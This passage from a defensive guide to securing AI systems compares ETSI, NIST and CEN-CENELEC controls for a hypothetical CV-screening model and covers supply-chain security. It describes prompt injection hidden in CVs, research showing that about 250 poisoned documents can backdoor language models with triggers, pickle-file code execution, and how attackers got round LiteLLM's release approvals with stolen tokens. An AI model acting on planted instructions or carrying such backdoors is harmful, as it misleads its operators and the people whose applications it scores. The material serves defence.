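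Provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires checks and "sanitisation" of data and inputs, which ETSI defines as cleaning and validating them to remove errors, inconsistencies and malicious content. Developers must repeat the checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning, which for the screening company means every round of hiring. ETSI doesn't specify the checks. A filter for corrupted files and duplicate applications would satisfy a lenient reading of the provision but would miss the coaching firm's odd phrase.

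Provision 5.4.2-2 recommends that System Operators analyse their logs for anomalies, security breaches and unexpected behaviour, but the preceding provision requires them only to keep logs. A company could therefore meet the mandatory logging provision without ever analysing its logs.

The ETSI standard specifies which subjects a company must address, but mostly leaves open how strong the controls must be. For example, Developers must give confidential model weights "proportionate" protection, and System Operators may consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when they choose controls for the risks they have found. A two-person firm and a bank could therefore both follow the standard with very different levels of security.

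One provision of the ETSI standard is too strict, because it requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", which nobody can currently guarantee. ETSI concedes elsewhere in the standard that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a company applies. Before promising a customer full compliance, a supplier should agree with them on what "withstand" means.

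### Where the baseline came from

The wording is broad partly because the text began as advice. In November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which covered design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The British government then consulted on its voluntary code of practice, which also covers the end of a system's life.

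ETSI took up the British work while it was still in progress. In slides for a workshop held under Poland's EU presidency, Scott Cadzow described the planned specification, TS 104 223, as based on the UK consultation. ETSI published it in April 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reports that it had 13 principles and 72 trackable items, as the current standard does.

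The specification became a European Standard in December 2025, after a three-month approval procedure. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* names the NCSC and CISA guidelines and the British code as the standard's foundations. The main change was in the document's status, as national standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standard. At least one trace of the text's origin remains, since the definition of End-users still refers to "the voluntary Code".

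### NIST's overlays

NIST's route suits organisations that already have many controls. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for any information system. A companion volume, 800-53B, lists a *baseline*, or starting set, of these controls for each of three levels of impact. The moderate baseline is for systems whose failure would do serious but not severe or catastrophic harm, and it contains nearly 300 controls and enhancements. An enhancement is an addition that strengthens a control, and NIST writes its number in brackets after the control's, as in SC-7(10).

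In an annotated outline from January 2026, NIST (2026) described how it is building its control overlays, which adapt these controls to AI, and gave examples from the overlay for predictive systems. NIST's staff take each attack in its taxonomy, with the known mitigations, and look for controls in the catalogue that would help. They mark the controls that an organisation with the moderate baseline should already have. They then tailor the controls to a use case, which can mean rewording a control, filling in a value it leaves blank or adding guidance on applying it to AI.

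The overlay for predictive AI has two use cases. One is a model that predicts equipment failures from sensor data, much like the Ohio firm's model for Army trucks. The other is recruitment, and it is almost exactly what the screening company sells. NIST describes a model that scans CVs, predicts each candidate's success and automates the initial screening. Its operator updates it after interviews and hires.

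The outline's entry for AC-6, least privilege, illustrates the method. In the catalogue, AC-6 requires an organisation to give users, and programs acting for them, only the access they need for their tasks. In the outline, NIST notes that the control is already in the moderate baseline and applies continuously, not just during training or deployment. NIST also assumes that the organisation may manage access to the AI system through the identity management it uses for everything else.

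NIST keeps the control's wording and adds guidance. Services, models and pipelines, as well as people, should have only the access rights they need. Organisations should consider giving the training pipeline, the inference service and any monitoring agent a unique identity, and limiting each to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. NIST expects these permissions to change as the system moves through its lifecycle. The entry ends by listing the attacks that the control addresses, NISTAML.011 (a form of model poisoning) and NISTAML.013 (a form of data poisoning).

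Under AC-6, the screening company's retraining account could only read new applications and write a new model file. The scoring service could read the model file but couldn't replace it, and recruiters could label only their own employer's applicants. An attacker who stole the scoring service's password then couldn't poison the next model, and a corrupt recruiter could distort only one employer's labels. AC-6 wouldn't stop the coaching firm, because its clients submit applications the same way everyone else does.

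NIST worked out eleven examples in this way. Five are already in the moderate baseline, and the other six would be additions, such as SC-7(10), on preventing data theft through the system's own outputs. None of the eleven changes a control's wording. NIST fills in a blank only in RA-5, on vulnerability scanning, where it proposes a scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation sets according to risk. The rest of the tailoring is guidance. This would suit an organisation with a mature security programme, since its staff could extend controls they already run.

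The outline is an early draft and is rough in places. The entry for SI-4(2), on real-time monitoring, discusses detecting poisoning and evasion but lists model extraction as the only relevant attack. A company that used the attack identifiers to check its coverage would wrongly conclude that this control doesn't address poisoning or evasion. NIST also names 48 controls and enhancements that it may include but has not yet tailored, ranging from input validation and provenance to automatic voltage controls for the power supply.

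The more serious gap for the screening company is prompt injection, which none of the eleven examples lists. SI-3(8) comes closest, with advice to check incoming data for system commands, as programs already do for malicious database queries. But a line asking the model to rate a candidate as outstanding contains no system command. NIST plans a separate overlay for generative AI and intends organisations to combine overlays when their systems need it. The screening tool will need both the predictive and generative AI overlays because it is a language model that does a predictive job. NIST's project page still lists the January outline as its newest overlay document, so for now the company has to find controls for prompt injection elsewhere.

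The method also assumes that an organization has already implemented the moderate baseline. A cloud provider that serves federal agencies may well have done so, but a start-up with twelve employees almost certainly hasn't, and would need to implement several hundred controls in addition to the overlay. NIST asked reviewers about this assumption and said that it would revisit it.

### The European draft

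CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), a draft of May 2026, is meant to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act. It covers only the risks specific to AI and leaves conventional security, which still applies, to other standards. It doesn't set up a separate risk management system, and providers are expected to feed the results into the one that the AI Act already requires.

A provider using the draft has several things to determine before it reaches any measures:

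- Clause 5 sets the overall framework, including the relationship between threats, vulnerabilities and measures.
- Clause 6 covers the system's circumstances: its operational context, its assets and how people deploy it.
- Clause 7 covers vulnerabilities specific to AI.
- Clause 8 covers the threats that could exploit them.
- Clause 9 covers the resulting risks, and which of them the provider can accept.

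For the screening company, the important circumstances are that strangers write the inputs, recruiters' decisions become labels, and the company retrains the model after every round. Its assets include the weights, the archive of applications and the hidden instructions. The model is vulnerable because it learns to favour whatever recruiters have rewarded and can mistake an applicant's text for the company's instructions. The fairly obvious threats are the coaching firm, the applicant who uses white text, and the competitor who wants a copy of the model.

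The draft defines a cybersecurity risk as a combination of how likely an incident is and how much loss or disruption it would cause. Suppose the company scores 10,000 applications a year. One applicant in 200 hides an instruction, and the company's filter misses a tenth of these, so five people a year get a score they didn't earn. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals an archive of 10,000 applications. That would expose an average of 100 people a year, although in most years nobody would be exposed. This is a reason not to spend the whole budget on the attack the company sees most often, since a rarer one may affect more people on average. But these figures are invented, and an undeserved interview is a different kind of harm from a leaked CV, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which risk is worse.

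Clause 10 requires the provider to consider how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of five problems: data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The five verbs come from Article 15(5). CEN-CENELEC use "control" more narrowly than is usual in security, to mean measures that limit or contain the consequences of an attack over time. Their general term is "measure".

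The coaching firm's attack shows why the five verbs are useful. The company might fill in the row for data poisoning like this:

- *Prevent*: cap the number of applications in a training batch that share an unusual phrase.
- *Detect*: insert phrases that are common among recently invited applicants into weak CVs, and see whether the new model's scores jump.
- *Respond*: hold back the new model and tell the employers concerned.
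- *Resolve*: remove the suspect applications and retrain.
- *Control*: keep the previous model in service in the meantime, and have recruiters read every application near the cut-off score.

A company that thinks only about prevention would stop after the first line. The cap might well fail, because the firm could vary its phrase. The other four measures would then determine how much damage the attack did.

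The draft also clears up two points that Article 15(5) leaves open. It defines a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that someone exploits to compromise the system. Configuration includes system prompts, so a badly written system prompt could count as a flaw. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, and clause 10 covers threats to generative models under a separate heading. That section is outside the grid and only about a page long, which is short for such a common attack. The draft's definition of data poisoning includes data that a model uses during inference, so a hidden line in a CV might also count as data poisoning. A provider should record which heading it has chosen and cover the attack thoroughly under that heading only.

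CEN-CENELEC promise that their draft standard will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, which the AI Act lacks. How well these criteria work will depend largely on the tests in clause 11. The documents that clause 12 requires would record the provider's reasoning. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the draft lets the provider justify an alternative.

The text is still a draft. The German public comment period ended on July 15, 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition of the draft. The listed publication date is January 12, 2027. Under a temporary measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), AI standards that do well in this consultation can skip the final vote, with comments held for the next version. If that happens here, the first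 edition may look much like the May draft, so the draft is a reasonable basis for planning. The presumption of conformity would still not apply until the Commission cites the standard.

### Two documents to use alongside

A security manager may come across two other titles that look like further routes to a list of controls. They serve different purposes.

In NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) arrange security outcomes under the six functions of the agency's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The overlays supply controls that could achieve such outcomes. Only one of the profile's three focus areas is securing AI systems. The others are using AI for cyber defence and resisting attackers who use AI. The profile can help a chief security officer decide what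 to fund, but it gives an engineer less guidance on what to build. The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft that drew more than 1,400 comments. NIST was still discussing changes to the profile's elements and contents in its *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session that spring.

ISO/IEC published the final version of the other document, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (ISO/IEC 27090), on October 14, 2026. It offers guidance to organisations of any size that develop or use AI. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page each on what the attack is, what it could do to the organisation, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps the attacks to assets and lifecycle stages. CEN-CENELEC took some of its definitions, including the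 one for data poisoning, from an earlier draft of this standard, so the standard is useful background for prEN 18282.

ISO27001security criticises the new standard for largely disregarding accidents and insiders. The screening company should take the point about insiders seriously, because its corrupt recruiter is effectively an insider. The recruiter works for a customer but has a legitimate account and can label training data. A list of threats from outside hackers could easily omit them.

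### Three lists for one model

The table gives a short list of controls for the screening company under each route. ETSI's column contains only "shall" provisions. NIST's contains the worked examples, with candidates marked as such. The European draft asks the company to choose measures that suit its own risks, so another provider could fill the last column differently.

| Attack | ETSI EN 304 223 | NIST outline | prEN 18282, as the company might apply it |
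|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Check and clean every new batch (5.2.1-4.1) | Separate, limited accounts for people and programs (AC-6) | Cap shared phrases, test for jumps in scores, retrain if needed (10.1) |
| Model poisoning | Assess the downloaded model's risks (5.1.2-4) and re-run its evaluations (5.2.3-3) | Threat modelling and vulnerability analysis (SA-11(2)); candidates: provenance (SR-4), authenticity (SR-11) | Verify the files' origin and keep a second model ready as a replacement (10.2) |
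| Evasion | Design for adversarial attacks (5.1.2-2); limit queries through an API (5.2.2-2) | Release only models that meet set quality metrics (SA-15(1)) | Train on reworded CVs; flag accounts that submit many near-copies (10.3) |
| Prompt injection | Check and clean inputs (5.2.1-4.1); give the tool minimal permissions (5.1.2-6) | No worked example; candidate: input validation (SI-10) | Pass on only text that a recruiter could see; flag CVs that contain instructions (10.6) |
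| Confidentiality attack | Limit queries through an API (5.2.2-2); protect weights (5.2.1-4.2) | Test for and prevent exfiltration (SC-7(10)); monitor in real time (SI-4(2)) | Return coarse scores; suspend accounts that send CVs in bulk (10.4) |
| Conventional attacks | Partly covered, for example by incident plans (5.2.2-5) | Assumed to be covered by the moderate baseline | Left to other standards |

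An API, in ETSI's column, is an interface through which customers' software can send requests to the model.

The lists mostly overlap. Under any of them, the company would examine the downloaded model before building on it, guard against poisoned data, and watch for attempts to copy the model through its outputs. An engineer with no time to read any standard could start with those three tasks and waste little effort.

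They also share the weakness of not setting numbers. ETSI's provision on APIs suggests limiting how often a customer can query a model but gives no rate, NIST leaves many values for the organisation to define, and the European draft aims for an "appropriate" level of resilience. Leaving the numbers open is defensible, because a limit of 500 queries a day might suit a small employer and be far too low for a large recruitment agency. But the agency might send as many genuine CVs in a morning as an evasion attack needs queries, so a simple limit high enough for the agency would also allow the attack. The company would do better to look for patterns, such as fifty versions of one person's CV.

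The standards differ most in how they treat conventional security. ETSI includes some of it, such as staff training and a published policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities. NIST assumes that the company has already done it, and the CEN-CENELEC draft leaves it out. A young company that adopted only that draft could protect itself carefully against data poisoning but still have no backups.

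ETSI also covers two matters that the company might overlook if it used only the other lists. Developers must manage the risks of functions that a system doesn't need. The screening tool needs only a score, but the general language model that the company downloaded can also write code and translate poetry, so the company should block every other kind of output. The company must also securely delete the applicable data and configuration details when it retires a model. NIST's overlay covers training, deployment and maintenance, but has no phase for retirement.

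The European draft is the most thorough about the aftermath of a successful attack because it considers response and repair separately for each kind of attack, whereas ETSI asks for an incident management plan and a recovery plan for the AI system as a whole. Separate treatment matters because a single generic plan tends to describe cases like a stolen password, which needs a reset. A poisoned model may require the company to find the bad examples and train again, which could take days.

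### When each route suits

ETSI's baseline suits a company that has no security programme for AI and wants to start one right away. It is final, only 16 pages long, and has two companion documents, one with implementation examples and one on assessing conformity. It works less well as evidence that a particular system is secure, because much depends on how the company interprets words such as "proportionate".

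NIST's overlays suit organisations that already use SP 800-53, namely federal agencies and many of their suppliers. These organisations can cover AI by extending controls that their staff and auditors understand. The overlays are probably the natural choice for the Ohio firm, since the Pentagon's existing requirements come from the same family of NIST publications and one of NIST's two use cases resembles the firm's product. However, the firm should treat the outline as a preview and check each control against its own list of attacks.

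The European draft suits providers that sell high-risk systems in the EU, such as the screening company. It takes more judgement to apply than the others, and a small team may find it laborious to work through circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks in sequence. But the company will have to justify its measures under Article 15(5) anyway, and the draft is the text most likely to bring a presumption of conformity.

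The company can combine these routes. It could meet ETSI's "shall" provisions first, since they include some of the conventional security that the European draft leaves out. It could then work through clauses 5 to 10 of the draft for its five attacks, and tag each measure with the matching NIST control. Adding the tags now would take little work, and would save some later if a federal agency became a customer. Most of the effort would go into working through the draft, which requires the company to think about its own system.

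### Deciding who does what

Each control also needs an owner. ETSI's roles apply mainly to organisations, so a company that holds three of them still has to decide largely for itself which employee should check each batch of applications.

The framework in *SecMLOps* (2026) extends existing MLOps roles to cover security. It is a methodology rather than a prescriptive implementation, so each company decides how to fit the duties to its own staff.

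At the screening company, the data engineer could check each new batch, and the machine learning engineer could re-run evaluations on the downloaded model. The engineer who runs the servers would manage the separate accounts under AC-6. A security lead would keep the list of threats up to date and have the authority to stop a release. Whoever has to deliver the new model on time shouldn't have that authority, because holding back a suspicious batch usually means missing a deadline.

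Some of these people will need training first, and ETSI's baseline requires companies to tailor AI security training to each person's role. The data engineer, for example, needs to know how to recognise a poisoned batch but not how to configure a firewall.

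## Securing the data, model files and pipeline

Most of what goes into the screening company's model comes from people the company doesn't control. Applicants write the CVs, a stranger uploaded the pre-trained model to a public repository, and volunteers maintain much of the code that does the training. Engineers can check all of this before they use it, and most of the checks take little effort, but they vary a lot in what they can detect. Although a program can detect a single changed byte in a file, no program can reliably show that a model's weights are free of a backdoor.

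### Checking the data

The easiest check is to ask who could have written or altered the data before it arrived. The company must assume that some applicants' text is hostile. Recruiters supply the labels, and the company at least knows their names and employers. An engineer might add a free set of sample CVs from the web to cover professions that the archive lacks, but the company should not use them if nobody knows who compiled them. Vetting sources doesn't catch bad data from a respectable source, such as the coaching firm's clients, who are real applicants with real careers.

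Once data has arrived, the engineers can calculate its *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file's contents. Changing one letter of one CV gives a completely different hash. The company can save each training set as a dated version, store its hash where the training account can't overwrite it, and recalculate the hash before training. If the two hashes differ, the data has changed. Keeping versions also lets the engineers see which applications each model was trained on and retrain it without the suspect ones.

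A hash can reveal only changes made after it was first calculated, so data that was already poisoned gets a valid hash. It also covers only the files that went into it. OpenSSF describes an attacker, often an insider, who edits a configuration file so that a model takes 70% of its data, rather than 50%, from a less reliable source. The records are intact and their hashes match, but the model learns from a worse mixture. The company should therefore also hash its configuration files and training code.

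Keeping old versions can also conflict with the GDPR, because an applicant can ask the company to erase their data and a frozen copy of the archive would still contain it. A workable compromise is to delete the record from every stored version, log the deletion without the person's details, and calculate new hashes.

Access limits, such as the narrow permissions under AC-6, matter because an attacker with a valid login can tamper with the pipeline directly. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine learning pipelines, cites IBM research showing that attackers with valid credentials could poison training data and steal models on Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Nobody should be able to edit both the training data and the test data, because they could corrupt a model and then change the test set so that it passes. These limits wouldn't stop a corrupt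 recruiter from mislabelling applications, since labelling them is part of the job.

Outlier filtering removes examples that look unlike the rest. Simple filters catch duplicates, corrupted files and CVs of absurd length. A more sophisticated method, known as spectral signatures, uses a model trained on the suspect data. The engineers take all the applications with the same label and record the model's internal representation *r*(*x*) of each one, which is a long list of numbers. They then find the direction *v* in which these representations vary most, and give each application a score:

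score(*x*) = ((*r*(*x*) − *r̄*) · *v*)²

where *r̄* is the average representation. If a backdoor has left a strong mark on the model, the poisoned examples tend to lie far out along *v*. The engineers remove the highest scorers and retrain.

This works only if the poisoned examples form a distinct group. The coaching firm's clients resemble other strong candidates in everything except one phrase, so they may not stand out. Filters also remove legitimate outliers, which can include CVs from people who changed careers or trained abroad. A model trained without such CVs may score those people badly.

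Some defences look for the backdoor after training. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) says these need full access to the model and a small set of clean examples. The screening company has the weights, and its staff could review a few hundred applications to make the clean set. The engineers might then search for a short phrase that raises the score of almost any CV. "Fluent in German" could reflect a real preference among employers, but a meaningless phrase would be worth investigating. The search is harder with text than with images, where a program can adjust a pattern gradually. It would also miss a trigger that isn't a fixed phrase, such as a writing style.

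### How few documents it takes

These checks matter more because poisoning a language model doesn't take an enormous amount of text. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which made the attack seem less practical against larger models because they train on more data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption.

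The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, or weights, from scratch. For each size, they used about 20 *tokens*, or word fragments, per parameter, a ratio that earlier work had found efficient. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

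A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish. To measure this, the researchers used *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁) )

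where *p* is the probability that a model assigns to each token, given the ones before it. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger counted as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made little difference to the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the tokens, as previously assumed, that would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

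Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, and the rate depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

The fine-tuning experiments are the most relevant to the screening company, because it fine-tunes models. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a freely downloadable model from Meta, on examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The model behaved normally without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success, so the company can't rely on a growing archive of honest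 applications to dilute the poisoned ones.

The number of examples needed may not always be 250. The behaviours tested, gibberish and a change of language, are simple, and a subtler one might need more. The experiments also stopped at 13 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on how far its training has progressed as well as on its size.

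Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) mistakenly credits them with showing that backdoors survive it. That paper examines the more worrying question of whether poisoned web text can make a finished agent carry out a harmful action.

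It's also uncertain how easily an attacker could get the documents into a training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset. But Wikipedia is a small part of large models' training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) therefore looks at text that attackers plant on web pages they don't own, and whether it gets through developers' data filters.

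Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have the advantage of moving second, since they can inspect both the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poison. The screening company can inspect only the model it downloaded, unless the developer has published the training data. That's a good reason to prefer a model with published data when two models perform about equally well.

### Why opening a model can run code

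A more immediate danger is that opening the downloaded model file can give an attacker control of the engineer's computer. A model file needs to hold little more than numbers, but many can also hold code that runs when the file is opened, because of how Python, the usual language of machine learning, saves objects.

Python's *pickle* format stores an object as a short program for rebuilding it, which Python runs when an engineer loads the file. The program can fetch a function by name and call it with inputs from the file. A legitimate model file uses this to rebuild tables of weights, but a malicious one can use it to run operating system commands that copy passwords or install malware. This happens during loading, before the model scores any CVs, and the model may still work perfectly afterwards. This is the "model serialization attack" that Congress told the Pentagon to address.

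Safetensors, a format developed by the model repository Hugging Face, stores a model's weights without any program code. The file begins with a header that lists each table of weights, with its name, number type, dimensions and position in the file. The rest is raw numbers, which the loader copies into memory without running any code from the file.

The format doesn't change the model's weights, so a backdoored model remains backdoored. It also doesn't protect against the other files in the download. Some models come with their own Python code, which the loading library will run if the engineer turns on an option to trust it. The company should leave that option off and choose a model whose design its library already supports. Using a supported design also makes it harder to hide what OpenSSF calls an architectural backdoor, in which extra layers in the model stay inactive until a trigger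 phrase appears.

If a model exists only as a pickle file, engineers can load it with the machine learning library PyTorch in a restricted mode that permits only a short list of functions. Versions of PyTorch before 2.6 had a flaw that let code in the file run anyway, so it's safer to load the file on an isolated machine with no stored passwords and no network connection, convert the weights to safetensors there, and use only the converted copy.

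### What a scanner's warning is worth

Repositories and companies also scan model files. A pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without running them and checks the functions they would call against a list of forbidden or permitted functions. A list of forbidden functions misses any dangerous function its author didn't think of. Using a list of permitted functions is safer, but it also flags harmless files that do something unusual.

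Attackers can also exploit differences between the scanner and the loader. Python executes pickle instructions one at a time, so a file can run malicious code at the start even if it is corrupt further on. A scanner that stops when it reaches corrupt data may report nothing. Malicious models that used this technique were found on Hugging Face in early 2025.

Even a good scanner gives mostly false alarms when malicious files are rare. Suppose that 1 file in 10,000 is malicious, and that a scanner catches 99% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a repository of a million files, 100 are malicious and the scanner catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean files, which makes about 100 false alarms for every real find. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a flagged file is malicious is

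P(malicious | flagged) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

or just under 1%. A scanner that caught every malicious file would hardly change this figure. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 50%, so a buyer comparing scanners should ask about false alarms first.

The right response to a warning depends on who receives it. The repository's staff can't delete 10,000 flagged files when 99 in 100 of the warnings are false. The screening company needs only one model, so it can easily reject a flagged file and pick another. On the same figures, a clean result lowers the chance of malicious code to about one in a million. It doesn't change the chance of a backdoor in the weights, because the scanner doesn't check for one.

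The company can avoid most of this trouble by refusing all pickle files. A program can identify a file's format with hardly any errors, so the company doesn't have to investigate thousands of doubtful cases.

### Signing a model

Suppose the company has found a model in a safe format. It still has to make sure that the files on its server are the ones that the developer released. An attacker might have taken over the developer's account on the repository, or an insider might have swapped the weights in the company's own storage just before training. A digital signature can reveal such a swap:

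1. The developer calculates a hash of every file in the model, including the configuration and vocabulary files as well as the weights.
2. The developer lists the file names and hashes in a *manifest*.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key and publishes the signature alongside the model. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but making one requires the private key.
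4. The company checks that the signature is valid and that it comes from the developer it expected.
5. The company recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest. If a file is missing, altered or not on the list, the company refuses to load the model.

Signing the manifest covers every file at once. This is useful because large models often come in dozens of files, and a small change to a configuration file can do as much harm as a change to the weights.

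OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a set of open-source tools for signing models and other software. Sigstore also supports "keyless" signing, in which the signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that expires within minutes. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. To verify a model, the company checks that the right account signed it, instead of checking for the right key. An attacker has no long-lived key to steal, but could still sign a model by stealing the account.

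Signing a model is only useful if somebody does step 4 properly. An attacker can tamper with a well-known model and sign the result with their own key. The signature will be valid, so only checking who signed the model will reveal the problem.

A developer's valid signature proves that someone with control of the developer's key or account signed those exact files, but not that the training data was clean, that the model is safe, or that the developer knew what was in the files. In October 2026, the company behind LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool that connects applications to language models, found that its own release pipeline had "built, signed and published" a version that contained malware (LiteLLM, 2026).

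### Recording how a model came about

A signature on the finished files says little about their history. *Build provenance* is a record of which system produced a file, from which source code and other inputs, and with which settings. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, grades how far a user can trust such a record:

- At level 1 the record exists, but its author could have made it up.
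- At level 2 a hosted build service creates and signs the record.
- At level 3 the service also isolates each build from the others and keeps the signing key away from the code that it's building.

SLSA was designed for software, where a build takes minutes. The equivalent for a model is a training run. A useful record for the screening tool would identify the base model, the version of the application archive, the training code and the settings, each by its hash. If the model later behaves strangely, the engineers can trace what went into it. Outsiders would find it much harder to check a large developer's record by repeating the training than to repeat a software build, since the training may have taken months on thousands of processors. An accurate record also doesn't show whether the training data was poisoned, so it helps the engineers find the poison only after they have reason to look.

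A *bill of materials* is a simpler document that lists a product's components. For the screening tool, it would list the base model, the datasets, the software libraries and the version of each. It would also list the components that those libraries depend on, which engineers easily forget.

CycloneDX and SPDX are the most common formats for software bills of materials that work for any programming language. CycloneDX has had fields for models and datasets since 2023, but OpenSSF says it does not yet cover key parts of a machine learning pipeline. The newest version of SPDX can also record information about AI. Either is good enough for a small company, which will spend more effort collecting the information than choosing the format.

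When someone announces that a component is dangerous, a company with a bill of materials can search it in minutes instead of asking every engineer. OpenSSF's GUAC tool can search across many models, so if a dataset turns out to be malicious, GUAC can help find every model that was trained on it and needs retraining. But a bill of materials doesn't itself detect malicious components. On the morning of the October attack, an up-to-date one would have listed the malicious version of LiteLLM as an ordinary component.

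Few reliable figures show how many companies sign their models or keep bills of materials for AI, so any estimate of adoption is partly guesswork. LiteLLM began signing its container images (ready-to-run software packages) only after an attack in March 2026, which suggests that signing often comes late. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw up a bill of materials covering at least a product's top-level software components, so the screening company would need one for its plug-in. The requirement doesn't mention training data, so manufacturers may well leave it out.

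### Two attacks on LiteLLM

Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026. The company's unusually frank accounts of both attacks show how stolen passwords and keys can defeat the controls described so far.

In March the attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner used in its build process. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, found that the build process installed the newest version of Trivy without specifying a version or checking a hash. Attackers had already compromised Trivy. According to the security advisory circulated by Schaumann (2026) in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, the compromise exposed a token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages.

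Attackers bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline and uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI on March 24. These versions searched each victim's computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's own. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Customers who ran the official container image were safe because it *pins* its components, installing specified versions even when newer ones are available.

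One victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, a business close to the screening company's. Mercor confirmed to Fortune (2026) that the attack had affected it. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen more than four terabytes of Mercor's data, including candidate profiles and video interviews. Mercor had not confirmed that claim when SecurityWeek reported it.

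LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) identified a shared build environment as a contributing factor. LiteLLM planned isolated environments and credentials that expire quickly. It released its next version from a rebuilt pipeline, which the attackers used seven months later.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, reconstructed what happened:

- On May 27, LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an experimental internal tool for running AI agents. Staff quickly removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.
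- On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub access token there. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's powers, although the tool needed only to propose changes to code.
- The attacker used it to extract more secrets, including tokens belonging to two engineers.
- The attacker then tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. The change needed an approval that the attacker couldn't get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.
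- A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could release a version. The attacker triggered the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The malicious version appeared on October 21 and stayed on PyPI for a little under two hours and in the container registry for almost an hour longer. Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026) reports an estimate by the security company Wiz that the malicious version was downloaded about 49,000 times. The number of victims is probably lower, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

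The approval rule failed because the attacker had the permissions of the person who could change it. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have removed the rule even if LiteLLM hadn't relaxed it. The more useful lessons are to revoke an exposed key immediately, even if the file that contained it has been deleted, and never to give an experimental tool an owner's credentials.

LiteLLM's customers had no say in any of that. The table considers what they could have done themselves.

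| Customer's precaution | March attack | October attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pin an older version | Effective | Effective |
| Wait a week before installing a new version | Effective | Effective |
| Accept only releases signed by LiteLLM | Probably effective, if LiteLLM had been signing its Python packages | Ineffective, because the real pipeline signed the malware |
| Accept only releases with provenance from LiteLLM's build system | Effective, if LiteLLM had published such records | Effective only if the record named the malicious repository and the customer checked |
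| Block connections to unfamiliar addresses | Effective against the theft of secrets | Probably effective |

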